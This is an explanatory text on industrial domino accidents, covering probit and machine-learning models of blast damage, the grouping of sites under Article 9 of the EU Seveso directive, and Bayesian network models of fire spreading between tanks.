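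### The probability of blast damage

A blast wave pushes inwards on a vessel, and the rush of air behind it drags the vessel sideways. Thin tank walls can buckle, especially above the liquid, where nothing inside supports them. The German standard DIN 4119 gives a formula for the buckling pressure based on wall thickness, diameter and liquid level. Stronger vessels may keep their shape but shift on their foundations and tear off attached pipes. The blast's duration also affects the damage, although most simple models use only the peak overpressure.

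The most accurate approach would be to simulate each vessel in detail. But nobody knows in advance exactly how an explosion will develop, so a detailed simulation would rest on guesses about the blast. Engineers instead use a *probit model*, which has the form

Y = a + b ln(D)

where D is the strength of the effect and a and b are constants fitted to damage data. For blast, D is the peak overpressure in pascals (1 kPa is 1,000 pascals). The probability of damage is the standard normal distribution at Y − 5, the area under a bell curve to the left of that value. The 5 is a convention that used to spare people from working with negative numbers. When Y is 5 the probability is 50 per cent, when it is 4 about 16 per cent, and when it is 6 about 84 per cent.

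A probit model is equivalent to assuming that similar tanks fail at different pressures, and that the logarithms of these pressures follow a bell curve. A large value of the constant b means that most of the tanks fail at nearly the same pressure.

Eisenberg and colleagues published the first such model for equipment in 1975, with a = −23.8 and b = 2.92 for every type. Salzano and Cozzani (2004) fitted separate constants for four types, because a steel sphere built to contain high pressure withstands a much stronger blast than a thin-walled tank. In *The analysis of domino accidents triggered by vapor cloud explosions* (2005), they combined these with simple models of overpressure at a distance, so that an engineer could estimate the probability of damage directly from the size of an explosion.

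A hypothetical explosion produces an overpressure of 20 kPa (20,000 Pa) at an atmospheric tank 100 metres away. The probit is Y = −18.96 + 2.44 ln(20,000) = 5.20, and the standard normal distribution at Y − 5 = 0.20 gives a 58 per cent probability of damage. At 200 metres the overpressure would be roughly half as great, so Y = −18.96 + 2.44 ln(10,000) = 3.51 and the probability is 7 per cent. In this example, doubling the distance reduces the probability of damage by a factor of about eight.

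This table gives Salzano and Cozzani's constants and the probabilities calculated from them. The last column uses the constants Zhang and Jiang published in 2008.

| Equipment | a | b | At 10 kPa | At 20 kPa | At 50 kPa | At 20 kPa, Zhang and Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tanks | −18.96 | 2.44 | 7% | 58% | 99% | 42% |
| Pressurised vessels | −42.44 | 4.33 | practically 0 | 0.0003% | 28% | 8% |
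| Elongated equipment, such as columns | −28.07 | 3.16 | 0.004% | 4% | 87% | 19% |
| Small equipment | −17.79 | 2.18 | 0.3% | 11% | 79% | 12% |

Necci reports that Zhang and Jiang used the same damage data as Salzano and Cozzani but fitted it differently. For atmospheric tanks, the two sets of constants give estimates that differ by an amount a risk analyst could accept, but for pressurised vessels at 20 kPa the estimates differ by a factor of about 30,000. The difference is greatest at low pressures, where few vessels fail and the estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. Neighbouring sites often experience pressures in this range because the blast has weakened by the time it crosses the boundary.

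### Why thresholds and probits disagree

At the 16 kPa threshold for atmospheric equipment, the probit Y is 4.66, which gives a 37 per cent probability of damage. It seems strange to treat escalation as not credible just below a pressure that damages more than a third of tanks. At 7 kPa, the lowest published threshold, the probability is about 1 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that the probit gives the probability of damage, while a threshold is for escalation. The data behind the probit include collapsed roofs, deformed walls and minor damage. Escalation requires the damaged tank to release enough of its contents to start a serious secondary event, and a half-empty tank with a dented roof may release only some vapour. The 2013 chapter on thresholds therefore has a section on criteria for the state of the damage and the intensity of the loss.

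This probably does not explain the whole gap. Even if only one damaged tank in ten released enough to start another accident, the probability of such an accident at 16 kPa would still be about 4 per cent. That is low, but an analyst would not normally ignore it once the primary explosion has happened. A threshold of 16 kPa is therefore conservative only if serious releases are quite rare among damaged tanks, which cannot be determined from the probit alone.

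The probit's 37 per cent is a probability of damage, so an analyst who treats it as the probability of a second major accident will overestimate the risk, perhaps by a large factor. The probability of escalation is the probability of damage multiplied by the chance of a large release and, for flammable substances, by the chance of ignition. After an explosion, ignition may be quite likely because fires are already burning.

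### Flying fragments

Fragment models multiply the probabilities of generation, impact and damage, and Tugnoli and colleagues show how to estimate each one.

The probability that a bursting vessel produces fragments is estimated from past accidents. Cracks tend to follow a limited number of patterns, each producing a typical number and shape of fragments. Gubinelli and Cozzani used a database of more than 180 accidents to estimate how often each pattern occurs. The probability also accounts for the chance that a crack stops before any piece breaks off.

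To estimate the probability that a fragment hits the target, the model first uses the energy of the explosion and the fragment's mass and shape to calculate how fast the fragment leaves and how the air slows it down. It then finds all the starting directions that would lead to the target. The probability of a hit is the probability that the fragment leaves in one of those directions. Some directions are more likely than others, and Tugnoli and others have published distributions of them for different types of vessel.

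The third probability, that a fragment damages the vessel it hits, is the weakest part of the calculation. A fragment can pierce a vessel, crush it or bounce off. There are formulas for how deeply a fragment penetrates metal, but no established criterion for whether the impact causes a serious release. Most analysts therefore set the probability of damage to 1, which overstates the risk from small or slow fragments.

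One possible fragment of the nitrogen vessel is a flattened piece weighing 80 kg and measuring 2.3 metres across. The probability that a burst produces it is 0.90 × 0.335, or about 0.30. The probability that it then hits a nearby propane vessel is 0.00212, and Tugnoli and colleagues assume that a hit always causes damage. The probability that a burst leads to escalation through this fragment is therefore about 0.00064. The paper gives a burst frequency of 0.00005 per year, so this sequence would happen about once in 31 million years.

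That is a very low frequency for one fragment and one target, but a large site has many of both. Even this small example, with three ways for the vessel to break, up to three fragments and four possible targets, has 112 cases to calculate. A blast threatening the same four targets would need only 15. For a chemical park with hundreds of vessels, the calculation has to be simplified.

In at least one useful test of the fragment models, Tugnoli and others applied them to a 1993 accident at the Milazzo refinery in Sicily. The actual outcome was among those to which the model gave a higher probability. A single accident cannot show whether the probabilities are right, since many different models could have ranked that outcome highly. Necci considers the methods for fragments less well established than those for blast, because few escalations by fragments are on record and many factors affect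 each one.

### A neural network and 76 data points

The latest attempt to improve on the blast probits is *Explosion induced domino effect assessment in the process industries* (2025), by Jiang, Yang and colleagues, again including Cozzani. They trained three kinds of machine-learning model to predict the probability of damage from the peak overpressure and the type of equipment. One model can cover all 13 types of equipment in their data, while the probit approach needs a separate equation for each.

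They compared the models by R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit:

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Salzano and Cozzani's probits (2004) | 0.71 |
| Zhang and Jiang's probits (2008) | 0.85 |
| Mukhim and colleagues' probits for 13 types (2017) | 0.93 |
| Convolutional neural network (2025) | 0.94 |
| Random forest (2025) | 0.95 |
| Deep neural network (2025) | 0.99 |

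The deep neural network's typical error (the root mean square error) was 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points of probability. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it is much more accurate than the traditional models. But its R² of 0.99 measures its fit to the training data. On held-back data, its R² was 0.93, the same as for Mukhim and colleagues' probits. The probits' R² probably also measures their fit to the data behind them, so the comparison is not exact. Still, it gives little reason to think that the network would predict new accidents much better.

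The larger problem is how little data there is. Jiang and colleagues list 76 data points, between 4 and 11 for each type of equipment. They held back one point for every five used in training, which leaves about 13 for testing, roughly one for each type. The deep network has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 96 units. With two inputs, it has about 46,000 adjustable numbers, fitted to about 63 data points. A network of that size can reproduce its training data almost perfectly without learning any general pattern.

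Some of the points are also nearly identical. For floating-roof tanks, five of the eleven lie between 136.1 and 137.9 kPa, all with a damage probability of 99.8 per cent or more. For spherical vessels, four of the eight lie between 108.8 and 110.3 kPa, also at nearly 100 per cent. These probably come from the same few original estimates. If one such point is in the training data and its near-copy is in the test data, the network can score well by memorising the first.

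The damage probabilities are also a difficulty, because most are not based on counts of failed tanks. Published sources usually describe the damage in words, such as "minor damage" or "unit moves and pipe breaks". Mukhim and colleagues proposed a way to convert these descriptions into probabilities. They sorted damage into four classes, from minimal (0 to 10 per cent) to catastrophic (90 to 100 per cent), and used the overpressure in each case to set its probability within the class's range. For example, the probability for moderate damage is 0.1 + 0.4 × (overpressure ÷ maximum overpressure).

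This method confuses severity with likelihood. It converts "minor damage" into a 10 per cent probability of damage, although the original source may have meant that minor damage was certain at that pressure. It also uses the overpressure to calculate the probability that the model then predicts from the overpressure, so a high R² partly measures how well the model has recovered the conversion rule.

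The damage probabilities in the dataset can be quite arbitrary. The collapse of a cone-shaped tank roof at 6.9 kPa has a damage probability of 50 per cent, while the collapse of an atmospheric tank's roof at 7.0 kPa has a probability of 10 per cent. For vertical pressurised vessels, the probability rises from 10 per cent at 81.6 kPa to 99 per cent at 88.4 kPa. Real vessels differ in age and design, so the pressures that damage them are unlikely to fall within such a narrow range.

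Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their data are scarce and come from varied sources, and that incomplete records prevented them from including blast duration or distance from the explosion. They hope that more accident data will improve the model. Their argument for needing machine learning is less convincing. They found only a moderate correlation (0.59) between overpressure and damage across the whole dataset and concluded that traditional models cannot handle such data. But the dataset mixes thin tanks with thick pressure vessels, so a moderate correlation is to be expected, and separate probits for each type of equipment already account for the difference.

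### Old estimates and scarce tests

The same weaknesses affect the probits, because they use much of the same data. Many of the 76 points come from a 1999 handbook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body. Nearly all the pressures from that handbook are multiples of half a pound per square inch (psi), such as 6.9 kPa (1 psi) and 13.8 kPa (2 psi), up to 137.9 kPa (20 psi). Measurements from real accidents would not fall so neatly on round numbers, so these pressures are more likely to be experts' estimates or readings from a chart.

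The older models draw on sources from the 1970s. Eisenberg and colleagues wrote their 1975 report to assess damage from marine spills. Salzano and Cozzani's 2005 paper cites a 1978 study of industrial hazards at Canvey Island in England and a 1977 handbook on the effects of nuclear weapons. A nuclear blast wave lasts much longer than one from an industrial explosion, so it can do more damage at the same peak pressure. Any figures taken from nuclear tests would therefore probably overstate the damage an industrial explosion would do to a chemical plant.

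The evidence on fire is better. Researchers have put gas vessels in real fires since at least the 1980s, and the time-to-failure formulas have been checked in two stages. But Landucci and colleagues had fewer tests for atmospheric tanks than for pressurised vessels, and atmospheric tanks fail in ways that depend less on internal pressure and are harder to capture in a simple model.

New accidents may not supply the missing blast data quickly. Explosions rarely happen near pressure gauges, so investigators often have to infer the overpressure from bent panels and broken walls. Using that figure to study how tanks respond to blast is partly circular, because the figure already depends on assumptions about how structures respond to blast. Controlled tests on full-size tanks would avoid this problem, but they are expensive and few have been done. For now, a calculated probability of blast damage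 at a neighbouring site is best read as a rough estimate, particularly for pressurised vessels at low overpressure, where the choice of constants can change it by several orders of magnitude.

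## How do authorities decide which sites form a domino group?

In the European Union, public authorities decide which sites form a domino group, and engineers can estimate the chance of damage at a neighbouring tank only after that decision. The law sets no distance, threshold or formula for grouping sites, so each country has developed its own method, and two authorities could group the same sites differently.

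### Article 9 step by step

Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) requires each member state to ensure that its competent authority, the public body that enforces the Seveso rules, identifies all the establishments or groups of establishments whose position, proximity and inventories may increase the risk or consequences of a major accident. This covers both lower-tier and upper-tier establishments. The word "may" means the authority has to find only that an increase is possible, not that it is likely or large.

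The authority can draw on operators' notifications, upper-tier safety reports, replies to its requests for more information, and inspections. A notification lists the substances on the site, their quantities and what the operator knows about the surroundings, but it need not contain accident scenarios. When both neighbours are lower-tier, the authority therefore starts with two inventories and no calculation of how far a fire or explosion at either site would reach.

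Because the authority receives notifications from all the operators, it may know more about an operator's surroundings than that operator reported. If so, it must give the operator the additional information if this is necessary to apply Article 9.

Once the authority has identified a group, the operators do most of the remaining work. They must exchange "suitable information" so that each can take account of the overall hazard in its prevention policy, safety management system, safety report and internal emergency plan. This applies "as appropriate", so belonging to a group does not oblige a lower-tier operator to write a safety report. The operators must also cooperate in informing the public and in supplying information to the authority that prepares the external emergency plan, which covers the response outside the site.

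Article 9 does not define "suitable information". One company might send its neighbour a list of substances, and another might send a full set of accident scenarios with distances and frequencies. Only the scenarios would let the neighbour estimate the heat or blast at its own tanks.

Article 9 also does not require operators to reduce the risk. An operator that discovers that its LPG sphere threatens a neighbour's tank can comply by telling the neighbour and revising its own documents. Any duty to insulate or move the sphere comes from the directive's general requirement that operators take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents. Inspectors usually check that requirement one site at a time. Larsen and colleagues found that most countries inspected each Seveso operator in an industrial park separately, and that few looked at the safety of the park as a whole.

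### Neighbours outside the directive

Operators in a domino group must also cooperate in informing neighbouring sites that the directive does not cover. If a refinery and a gas depot form a domino group, their operators should tell the owner of a small paint store next door what accidents could happen. Article 9 does not oblige the owner to tell the refinery's operator what is stored there.

On a strict reading, a domino group also needs at least two Seveso establishments, since the criterion is the proximity of "such establishments" to each other. A fuel depot whose only neighbour is a 40-tonne LPG store would not form a group with it, even though an LPG fire could ignite the depot, because the lower-tier limit for LPG is 50 tonnes.

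Some countries have narrowed this gap. According to the European Commission's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), which the consultancy Amec Foster Wheeler compiled from national reports for 2012 to 2014, Hungary extended its Seveso legislation to high-priority sites with as little as a quarter of the lower-tier quantity. Finland requires internal emergency plans at some sites that hold more than about a fifth of that quantity, and inspects them every five years. Either rule could apply to the 40-tonne store. Larsen and colleagues add that, in more than one country, safety reports cover non-Seveso neighbours as external sources of risk.

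### What changed from 1996

Under Article 8 of the 1996 directive, the authority relied on information that operators submitted. The 2012 directive also lets it use information it requests or finds through inspections, which can help when an operator's documents understate how far an accident could spread. It also newly requires authorities to pass information back to operators, and operators to cooperate in informing neighbouring sites outside the directive's scope. In 1996, operators had to cooperate in informing only the public and the emergency planners.

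The wording of the test changed slightly, from the "likelihood and the possibility or consequences" of a major accident in 1996 to the "risk or consequences" in 2012. This probably simplified the wording without setting a new standard, since risk in the directive already means a kind of likelihood. Neither version sets a distance like the 500 metres in the 1982 directive.

### Italy: a wide group, then a narrower one

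*Criteria for the identification and management of domino effects* (Marrazzo and Ricchiuti, 2025) describes an Italian procedure in which the authority draws up a preliminary group, and calculations by the operators then confirm or reduce it.

In the first round, the authority looks for source establishments, where an accident could produce damaging effects inside the boundary of another site, called the receptor establishment. It takes the damage distances from safety reports, notifications and land-use planning documents and compares them with a map of the area. If the information is missing, the authority assumes damage could reach 1,000 metres from the source's boundary. Companies in the same industrial park automatically form one preliminary group.

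In the second round, the operators share information, and each one identifies the vulnerable equipment inside the damage area, such as tanks, large vessels and pipelines. The operator estimates the probability of damage to each item, usually with a probit model, and works out how much worse a second accident would make the outcome. Operators must also report any special circumstances that would let an accident spread under milder conditions than the authority assumed. They then either declare that they have found no domino scenarios or list the scenarios with their frequencies, consequences and protective measures. The authority uses these replies to decide the final group.

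The 1,000-metre rule sensibly encourages companies to supply good information, because they stay in the preliminary group if their information is poor but may be able to show that they do not belong there if it is good. But the second round depends on calculations by companies that may prefer to be left out, and an operator's choice of probit constants could decide whether a scenario appears on the list.

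The choice of blast threshold also matters, because an authority that applied a higher one would draw smaller groups. Aprile, Romano and colleagues report in *Criteria for the Frequency and Magnitude Evaluation of Domino Effects* (2004) that Italian guidelines from 1994 used a threshold of 0.3 bar (30 kPa), nearly twice the 16 kPa that Tugnoli and colleagues use for atmospheric equipment.

The rule for industrial parks avoids these problems, but it requires a clear definition of an industrial park. Larsen and colleagues found only two countries that could supply a legal definition. Participants at their workshop struggled to write one that covered all the relevant places and no others. A company just inside a park would join the preliminary group automatically, while an identical company across the road would join only if a damage distance reached that far.

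### Slovakia: the operator starts

Holla, Kockar and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches, Methods and Techniques for Risk Assessment of Major Industrial Accidents*, describe a method that Slovakia introduced in 2015. It is a manual for companies to follow. After collecting the necessary documents, the operator goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the hazardous equipment.
2. It selects the items that could start an accident, partly from the site's own accident history.
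3. It calculates the effects of those accidents to find the equipment that could suffer a secondary event.
4. It analyses the potential domino effects in detail, with simulations or experiments if necessary.

Holla and colleagues think Slovakia does not need models that follow an accident through several stages. They estimate that only 20 to 25 per cent of the roughly 100 companies under the accident law have a neighbour with a sizeable quantity of hazardous substances. Few of the companies use anything more elaborate than ALOHA, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency, to calculate the consequences of an accident. For a country with few clusters, a simple method is probably better than a complex one that companies don't use.

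A method that starts with operators' own assessments can still produce contradictory answers. The European Commission's 2017 analysis describes an industrial park in northern Sweden with three upper-tier establishments and several other installations. The companies shared some facilities but had different safety cultures. One operator might identify possible interactions with several neighbours while the others identified no domino effects. An authority that relied on a single operator's report could therefore have grouped several companies or none, depending on which report it read.

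Larsen and colleagues mention one country where operators who did not want to analyse domino effects together each had to analyse how their own installations could affect the neighbours. They then compared the results. This practice would expose such disagreements, and it lets each company analyse the tanks it knows best.

### Britain, Belgium and the use of planning zones

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* also let the British authority choose its method, but they are more explicit than the directive about what information it may use and must share. Regulation 24 allows the authority to use information obtained under planning law, which requires companies to get consent to store large quantities of hazardous substances. When the authority identifies a domino group, it must give every operator in the group the name and address of each establishment.

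The operators must then set up arrangements for exchanging information. Upper-tier operators must use the results in their safety reports, their emergency plans and the information they give to people whom an accident could affect. Sites outside the regulations must be told that they are close to a domino group, but the operators have to give them further details only "in appropriate cases".

According to the European Commission's 2017 analysis, authorities in Greece, Spain and the United Kingdom identify domino establishments when they consider permits, using the risk zones in their land-use planning policies. This saves work, but planners usually draw these zones to protect people, who are much more easily harmed than tanks. Holla and colleagues give a German planning value of 1.6 kW/m² for heat radiation, little more than strong sunlight. The usual threshold for an atmospheric tank is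 15 kW/m² if help arrives within 10 minutes. Heat radiation falls roughly with the square of the distance from a fire, so a zone based on the German value would reach about three times as far as one based on the tank threshold. An authority that used the larger zone to identify domino groups would include many sites that the fire could not damage.

Planning zones also differ in how they treat unlikely accidents. French authorities traditionally draw them around the worst accident that each source of risk could cause, whatever its probability. Holla and colleagues note that probabilistic techniques have become more common there since the 2012 directive. The inner French zone covers effects that could kill people or destroy equipment. Dutch planners calculate individual risk, with a reference value of one in a million per year for built-up areas. If a depot could have an enormous explosion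 once in 100 million years, its neighbour could lie inside the inner French zone but well outside the Dutch one. An authority that derived domino groups from these zones could therefore group the two sites under the French approach but not under the Dutch one.

Belgium separates the establishments that could cause a domino effect from those that one could reach, which none of these zones can do alone. The distinction matters because a company that can only suffer an accident needs different measures from one that can only cause it, and a plain list of group members doesn't show which is which. Belgium also holds meetings where the operators discuss how to reduce the hazards.

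### Three sites in a row

Suppose three establishments lie along a road. Site A is an LPG depot, where an explosion could damage tanks up to 300 metres away. Site B, a solvent store, is 200 metres from A, and an explosion there could cause damage up to 280 metres away. Site C, a pesticide warehouse, is 250 metres beyond B. An explosion at A could damage B, and one at B could damage C, but C is 450 metres from A and outside its range.

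Suppose that A and B each have a major explosion of their own once in 10,000 years. An explosion at A causes one at B in one case out of five, and an explosion at B causes an accident at C in one case out of ten. The frequencies of an accident at C because of its neighbours are:

- starting at B: 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years
- starting at A and passing through B: 0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.000002 per year, or once in 500,000 years

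Site A therefore accounts for one sixth of the domino risk at C, although it cannot damage C directly.

The wording of Article 9 fits a single group of A, B and C, because the presence of A makes an accident at C more likely and the presence of C could worsen the consequences of an explosion at A. But it fits two pairs, A with B and B with C, almost as well, because each pair also meets the test.

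Two pairs, A with B and B with C, can be enough to calculate the frequency of an accident at C. B has to raise its own accident frequency from 0.0001 to 0.00012 per year to include explosions that start at A, and give C the new figure. C then multiplies it by 0.1 to get the correct total of 0.000012 per year. If B gives C only the frequency of accidents that start on its own site, C's estimate will be a sixth too low. Holla and colleagues describe the same adjustment for accidents within one company, where the operator adds the domino frequency to the equipment's ordinary accident frequency.

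Emergency planning is a stronger reason for treating the sites as one group. If an explosion at A starts a fire at B, the fire service may already be busy at A when C needs help. C's emergency plan should allow for this, and A's safety report should mention that its explosion could end in a pesticide fire. Neither operator would learn this by exchanging information only within its own pair. In Britain, C would automatically receive A's name and address if the sites formed one group, but would have to rely on B or the authority to mention A if they formed two.

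The Italian criteria could lead to different groupings of the same three sites, even with no change in their tanks. Marrazzo and Ricchiuti note that a receptor can also be a source, which would allow the authority to link all three through B. If A had not supplied its damage distances, the 1,000-metre rule would make C a direct receptor of A, and the three would clearly form one group. If the sites stood in an industrial park, they would form one group without any calculation.

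Linking sites through their neighbours needs a limit, however. In a port with ten establishments in a row, each able to reach only the next with a probability of 0.1, an accident at the first would reach the last in one case out of a billion. If all ten formed a single group, companies would exchange scenarios that hardly matter to them. One reasonable rule would be to keep a distant site in the group if the combined probability of reaching it would be high enough to count for a direct link. In the three-site example, the probability that an explosion at A leads to an accident at C is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Few authorities would ignore a direct link with that probability, so C would stay in the group.

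### How many groups there are

The nearest thing to a European count of domino groups is about fifteen years old. Larsen and colleagues collected figures from 14 countries, which had 353 groups with possible domino effects, 282 of them in industrial parks. They concluded that the total could well exceed 400, since the 14 countries were about half of those applying the directive. Doubling the figure would give about 700, so even the rough total is uncertain. They also found that not all countries had identified their domino establishments about ten years after this became mandatory.

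Published figures for individual countries are harder to find. Slovakia is an exception, although Holla and colleagues count establishments and their neighbours there, and not groups:

| Year | Seveso establishments designated | Neighbouring Seveso establishments | Neighbouring sites outside Seveso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 47 | 32 | 61 |
| 2018 | 44 | 23 | 45 |
| 2019 | 42 | 26 | 45 |
| 2020 | 45 | 29 | 45 |

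In 2020, 45 of the 74 neighbours that Slovak authorities considered relevant (61 per cent) were outside the Seveso directive. If this share is typical of other countries, a search there limited to pairs of Seveso establishments would also miss most such neighbours. Slovakia has few large chemical clusters, though, so the share may be lower around a port such as Antwerp or Rotterdam.

The number of neighbours counted in Slovakia fell by 27 per cent between 2017 and 2018, while the number of designated establishments fell by only three. Industry probably did not change that quickly, so much of the fall may reflect different decisions about which neighbours to include. The 45 designated establishments are about half of the country's total, which Holla and colleagues put at roughly 80 in one place and 100 in another. This proportion is about double the share of companies they describe as having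 neighbours with a sizeable stock.

### What governments report

Member states must report regularly to the European Commission on how they apply the directive. In their reports for 2012 to 2014, several stated that the duty on domino effects was well established, and most reported that they knew which establishments were involved and how many there were. France and Germany organised joint safety exercises, and Finland published guidelines on cooperation for operators. Lithuania reported that communication could be harder between very close neighbours that compete commercially.

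The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 December 2014* (2014) set out a new reporting form that replaced the earlier description with a number. Its only question on domino effects was how many groups the authorities had identified by the end of the reporting period. The form had no question on how they identified the groups or whether the operators had exchanged any information.

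All member states submitted reports under this form for 2015 to 2018 and for 2019 to 2022, and the Commission published them, so readers could look for the counts country by country. However, neither of the Commission's summaries has a section on domino effects. The headings in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) cover the number of establishments, emergency plans, public information, inspections, penalties and major accidents.

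The next reporting form, set by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/113* (2025), no longer requires this number. Domino effects appear only in an optional remark on the quality of implementation, which also covers safety reports, emergency plans, land-use planning and several other subjects. The form still requires numbers for missing safety reports, missing or untested emergency plans and missed inspections. The decision applies from 1 January 2027, and member states will first use the form to report on 2023 to 2026, with reports due by 30 September 2027.

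The Commission says it wanted to streamline the form to make the information more accurate and comparable. This is a fair criticism of the old question, since the three sites along the road could count as one group or two, and a park with twenty companies could count as one. If countries use different definitions, their numbers cannot show which has more domino hazards. Member states still wanted to discuss the definition of domino effects in April 2024, nine years after the 2012 directive took effect.

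The Commission could have made the counts of domino groups comparable by agreeing on a definition, but it chose to stop requiring them. Even inconsistent counts had some use, because a country with a large chemical port that reported no groups would have attracted questions. From 2027, a country can leave the remark blank whether or not it has done anything about Article 9.

### Can anyone tell whether Article 9 works?

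The accident record is little help in judging whether cooperation between sites prevents domino effects. Holla and colleagues report that the EU's accident database, eMARS, recorded 11 events with domino effects between 2010 and 2019, about one a year. Some may have stayed inside a single site, where Article 9 would make little difference. Even if better cooperation halved the number, it would take about ten years to distinguish the improvement from chance.

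Evidence on legal compliance is mostly indirect. The European Commission's report for 2015 to 2018 states that 16 member states were late in writing the 2012 directive into national law and that the Commission found problems with how 16 had done so, but it does not link these problems to domino effects in particular. The Commission's 2025 report comes closer to one purpose of Article 9, the supply of information for external emergency plans. In 2022, authorities had not tested 21 per cent of existing plans in the previous three years. Member states mostly blamed the pandemic, but another reason they gave was that the necessary input for the plans was not arriving. This is weak evidence about Article 9 because that input comes from upper-tier operators generally, not only from domino groups.

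The Slovak evidence is more direct. Holla and colleagues report that most of the Seveso establishments with neighbouring companies considered the Slovak rules appropriate and noticed better cooperation and awareness. The companies were judging their own conduct, and regulated companies have reasons to sound cooperative. Still, the operators found their neighbours' data useful for their own risk assessments, which is the benefit Article 9 should bring.

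A better test would not be very difficult. An independent team could apply the same method to a sample of neighbouring establishments in several countries and compare the results with the authorities' lists, which would show whether authorities miss groups. It could then ask each operator how an accident next door would affect its own site, which would show whether operators have learned anything from the exchange of information.

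Some of the material for the second part may already exist, because Bulgaria and Cyprus encourage operators to exchange information in writing so that inspectors can check the record later. Neither the old reporting form nor the new one has a question about such checks.

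## How do models follow an accident through a whole cluster?

A domino group may contain hundreds of tanks and vessels that can damage one another, so estimating the heat or blast at one neighbouring tank covers only the first step of a domino effect. Some established methods stop at that step. *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches* (Rostami, 2012) describes a 2005 method by Cozzani and others in which the analyst lists every combination of units that the primary event could damage and multiplies the probabilities. The combinations include only these secondary units, not the units they could damage in turn.

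Suppose that tank A is on fire. The fire spreads to tank B with probability 0.3 and to tank C with probability 0.1, and if B burns, it ignites C with probability 0.4. A model that stops at secondary events gives C a probability of 0.1. But the fire can also reach C through B, which happens if A does not ignite C directly (0.9), B catches fire (0.3) and B then ignites C (0.4):

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.208

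C is therefore about twice as likely to burn as the simpler model suggests. The best place for protection also changes, because blocking the route from A to B would reduce C's probability of burning to 0.1, while blocking the direct route from A to C would reduce it only to 0.12. If C belongs to a different company, the most useful fire wall for C might be between A and B, on another company's land. Khakzad (2021) points out in *A Tutorial on Fire Domino Effect Modeling Using Bayesian Networks* that ignoring later steps can lead companies to underestimate the risk and put safety measures in the wrong places.

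This example is easy because C cannot ignite B. If it could, with the same probability of 0.4, B's probability of catching fire would rise from 0.3 to 0.328, and neither tank could be assessed without the other. The number of routes also grows quickly as tanks are added. From one burning tank, a fire could reach nine others in 362,880 different orders.

### Fires that add up

The heat from two fires burning at the same time also adds up, which engineers call a synergistic effect. If fires at A and B each expose C to 10 kW/m², neither alone reaches the usual threshold of 15 kW/m² for an atmospheric tank, but together they reach 20. By the time-to-failure formula, C would last less than half as long at 20 kW/m² as at 10.

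Rostami gives a similar example with three tanks of petrol and xylene. A fire at the largest tank would expose the furthest one to 8.3 kW/m², and a fire at the middle tank would expose it to 9.3 kW/m². An analyst checking each fire separately would conclude that the furthest tank was safe, but both fires together would expose it to 17.6 kW/m².

Adding the effects makes more sense for fires than for explosions. A tank fire can burn for hours, while a blast wave lasts seconds at most, so two blasts would rarely arrive together. When two fires are on opposite sides of a tank, adding their effects probably overestimates the danger, because each part of the wall faces only one of them.

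Synergy matters most where the first fire is likely to spread, and even a strong effect can add little to the total risk where it is not. *Risk Assessment of Industrial Domino Effects Using Stochastic Petri Nets* (Amira and Innal, 2025) studies a row of three petrol tanks. A fire at the middle tank raises the far tank's probability of catching fire 25-fold, from 0.0006 to 0.015. But the middle tank catches fire in only 0.3 per cent of fires at the first tank, so this route adds 7 per cent to the far tank's frequency of fire.

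### Why the order of events matters

An event tree seems a natural way to follow a chain, but Khakzad shows that two analysts can draw equally logical trees and get different answers. In his example, a fire at A ignites B with probability 0.4, or 0.6 if C is also burning. It ignites C with probability 0.3, or 0.5 if B is also burning. One analyst begins the tree with B and the other with C. The table compares the results with those of a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that allows both tanks to catch fire in the same step:

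| Outcome of a fire at A | Tree starting with B | Tree starting with C | Dynamic Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| B burns, then C | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| C burns, then B | 0.108 | 0.180 | 0.108 |
| B and C catch fire together | – | – | 0.120 |
| Both burn, in any order | 0.308 | 0.320 | 0.368 |

(The tutorial prints one of these figures as 0.0108, but the calculation behind it, 0.18 × 0.6, gives 0.108.)

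The tree that starts with B gives the sequence from B to C a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which ignores the possibility that A has already ignited C. The probability that A ignites B but not C is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Multiplying that by 0.5 gives a probability of 0.14 that B, rather than A, ignites C.

The totals differ only moderately, but the most likely sequence has the fire spreading first to B in one tree and to C in the other. A fire crew relying on the trees could cool a different tank depending on who drew them.

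### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events joined by arrows. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. *Domino Effect Analysis Using Bayesian Networks* (Khakzad, Khan and colleagues, 2013) applied the technique to domino effects. Khakzad's thesis, written under his full surname, Khakzad Rostami, explains the method in detail.

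Each tank or vessel is a node, and an arrow from one to another means that an accident could spread in that direction. The analyst builds the network outwards from the primary unit:

1. Calculate the heat or blast at each nearby unit and discard those below the escalation threshold.
2. Estimate the probability of damage to the others, usually with a probit model, and take the most probable as the secondary unit.
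3. Add the effects of the units now burning and repeat the procedure for tertiary and later units.

Software then combines the tables to calculate the probability that each unit has an accident.

In the tutorial's basic example, five identical petrol tanks stand in a row, and each burning tank exposes its neighbours to 40 kW/m². Khakzad uses a simplified ignition probability of 1 − 15/Q, where Q is the heat in kW/m², which gives 0.63 for fire spreading from one tank to the next. If tank 2 catches fire, the probabilities are 0.63 for tanks 1 and 3, 0.39 for tank 4 and 0.24 for tank 5.

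Rostami's larger case study has eight tanks, each holding 2,000 tonnes of petrol. The total frequency of a pool fire or vapour cloud explosion at the first tank, D1, is 1.2 in 100,000 per year. About one in 40 of these accidents spreads at least once, and about one in 6,000 reaches a third level. Rostami notes that the first step is the least likely. Each later step reduces the probability by only about a factor of ten, so he argues that companies should plan for several levels.

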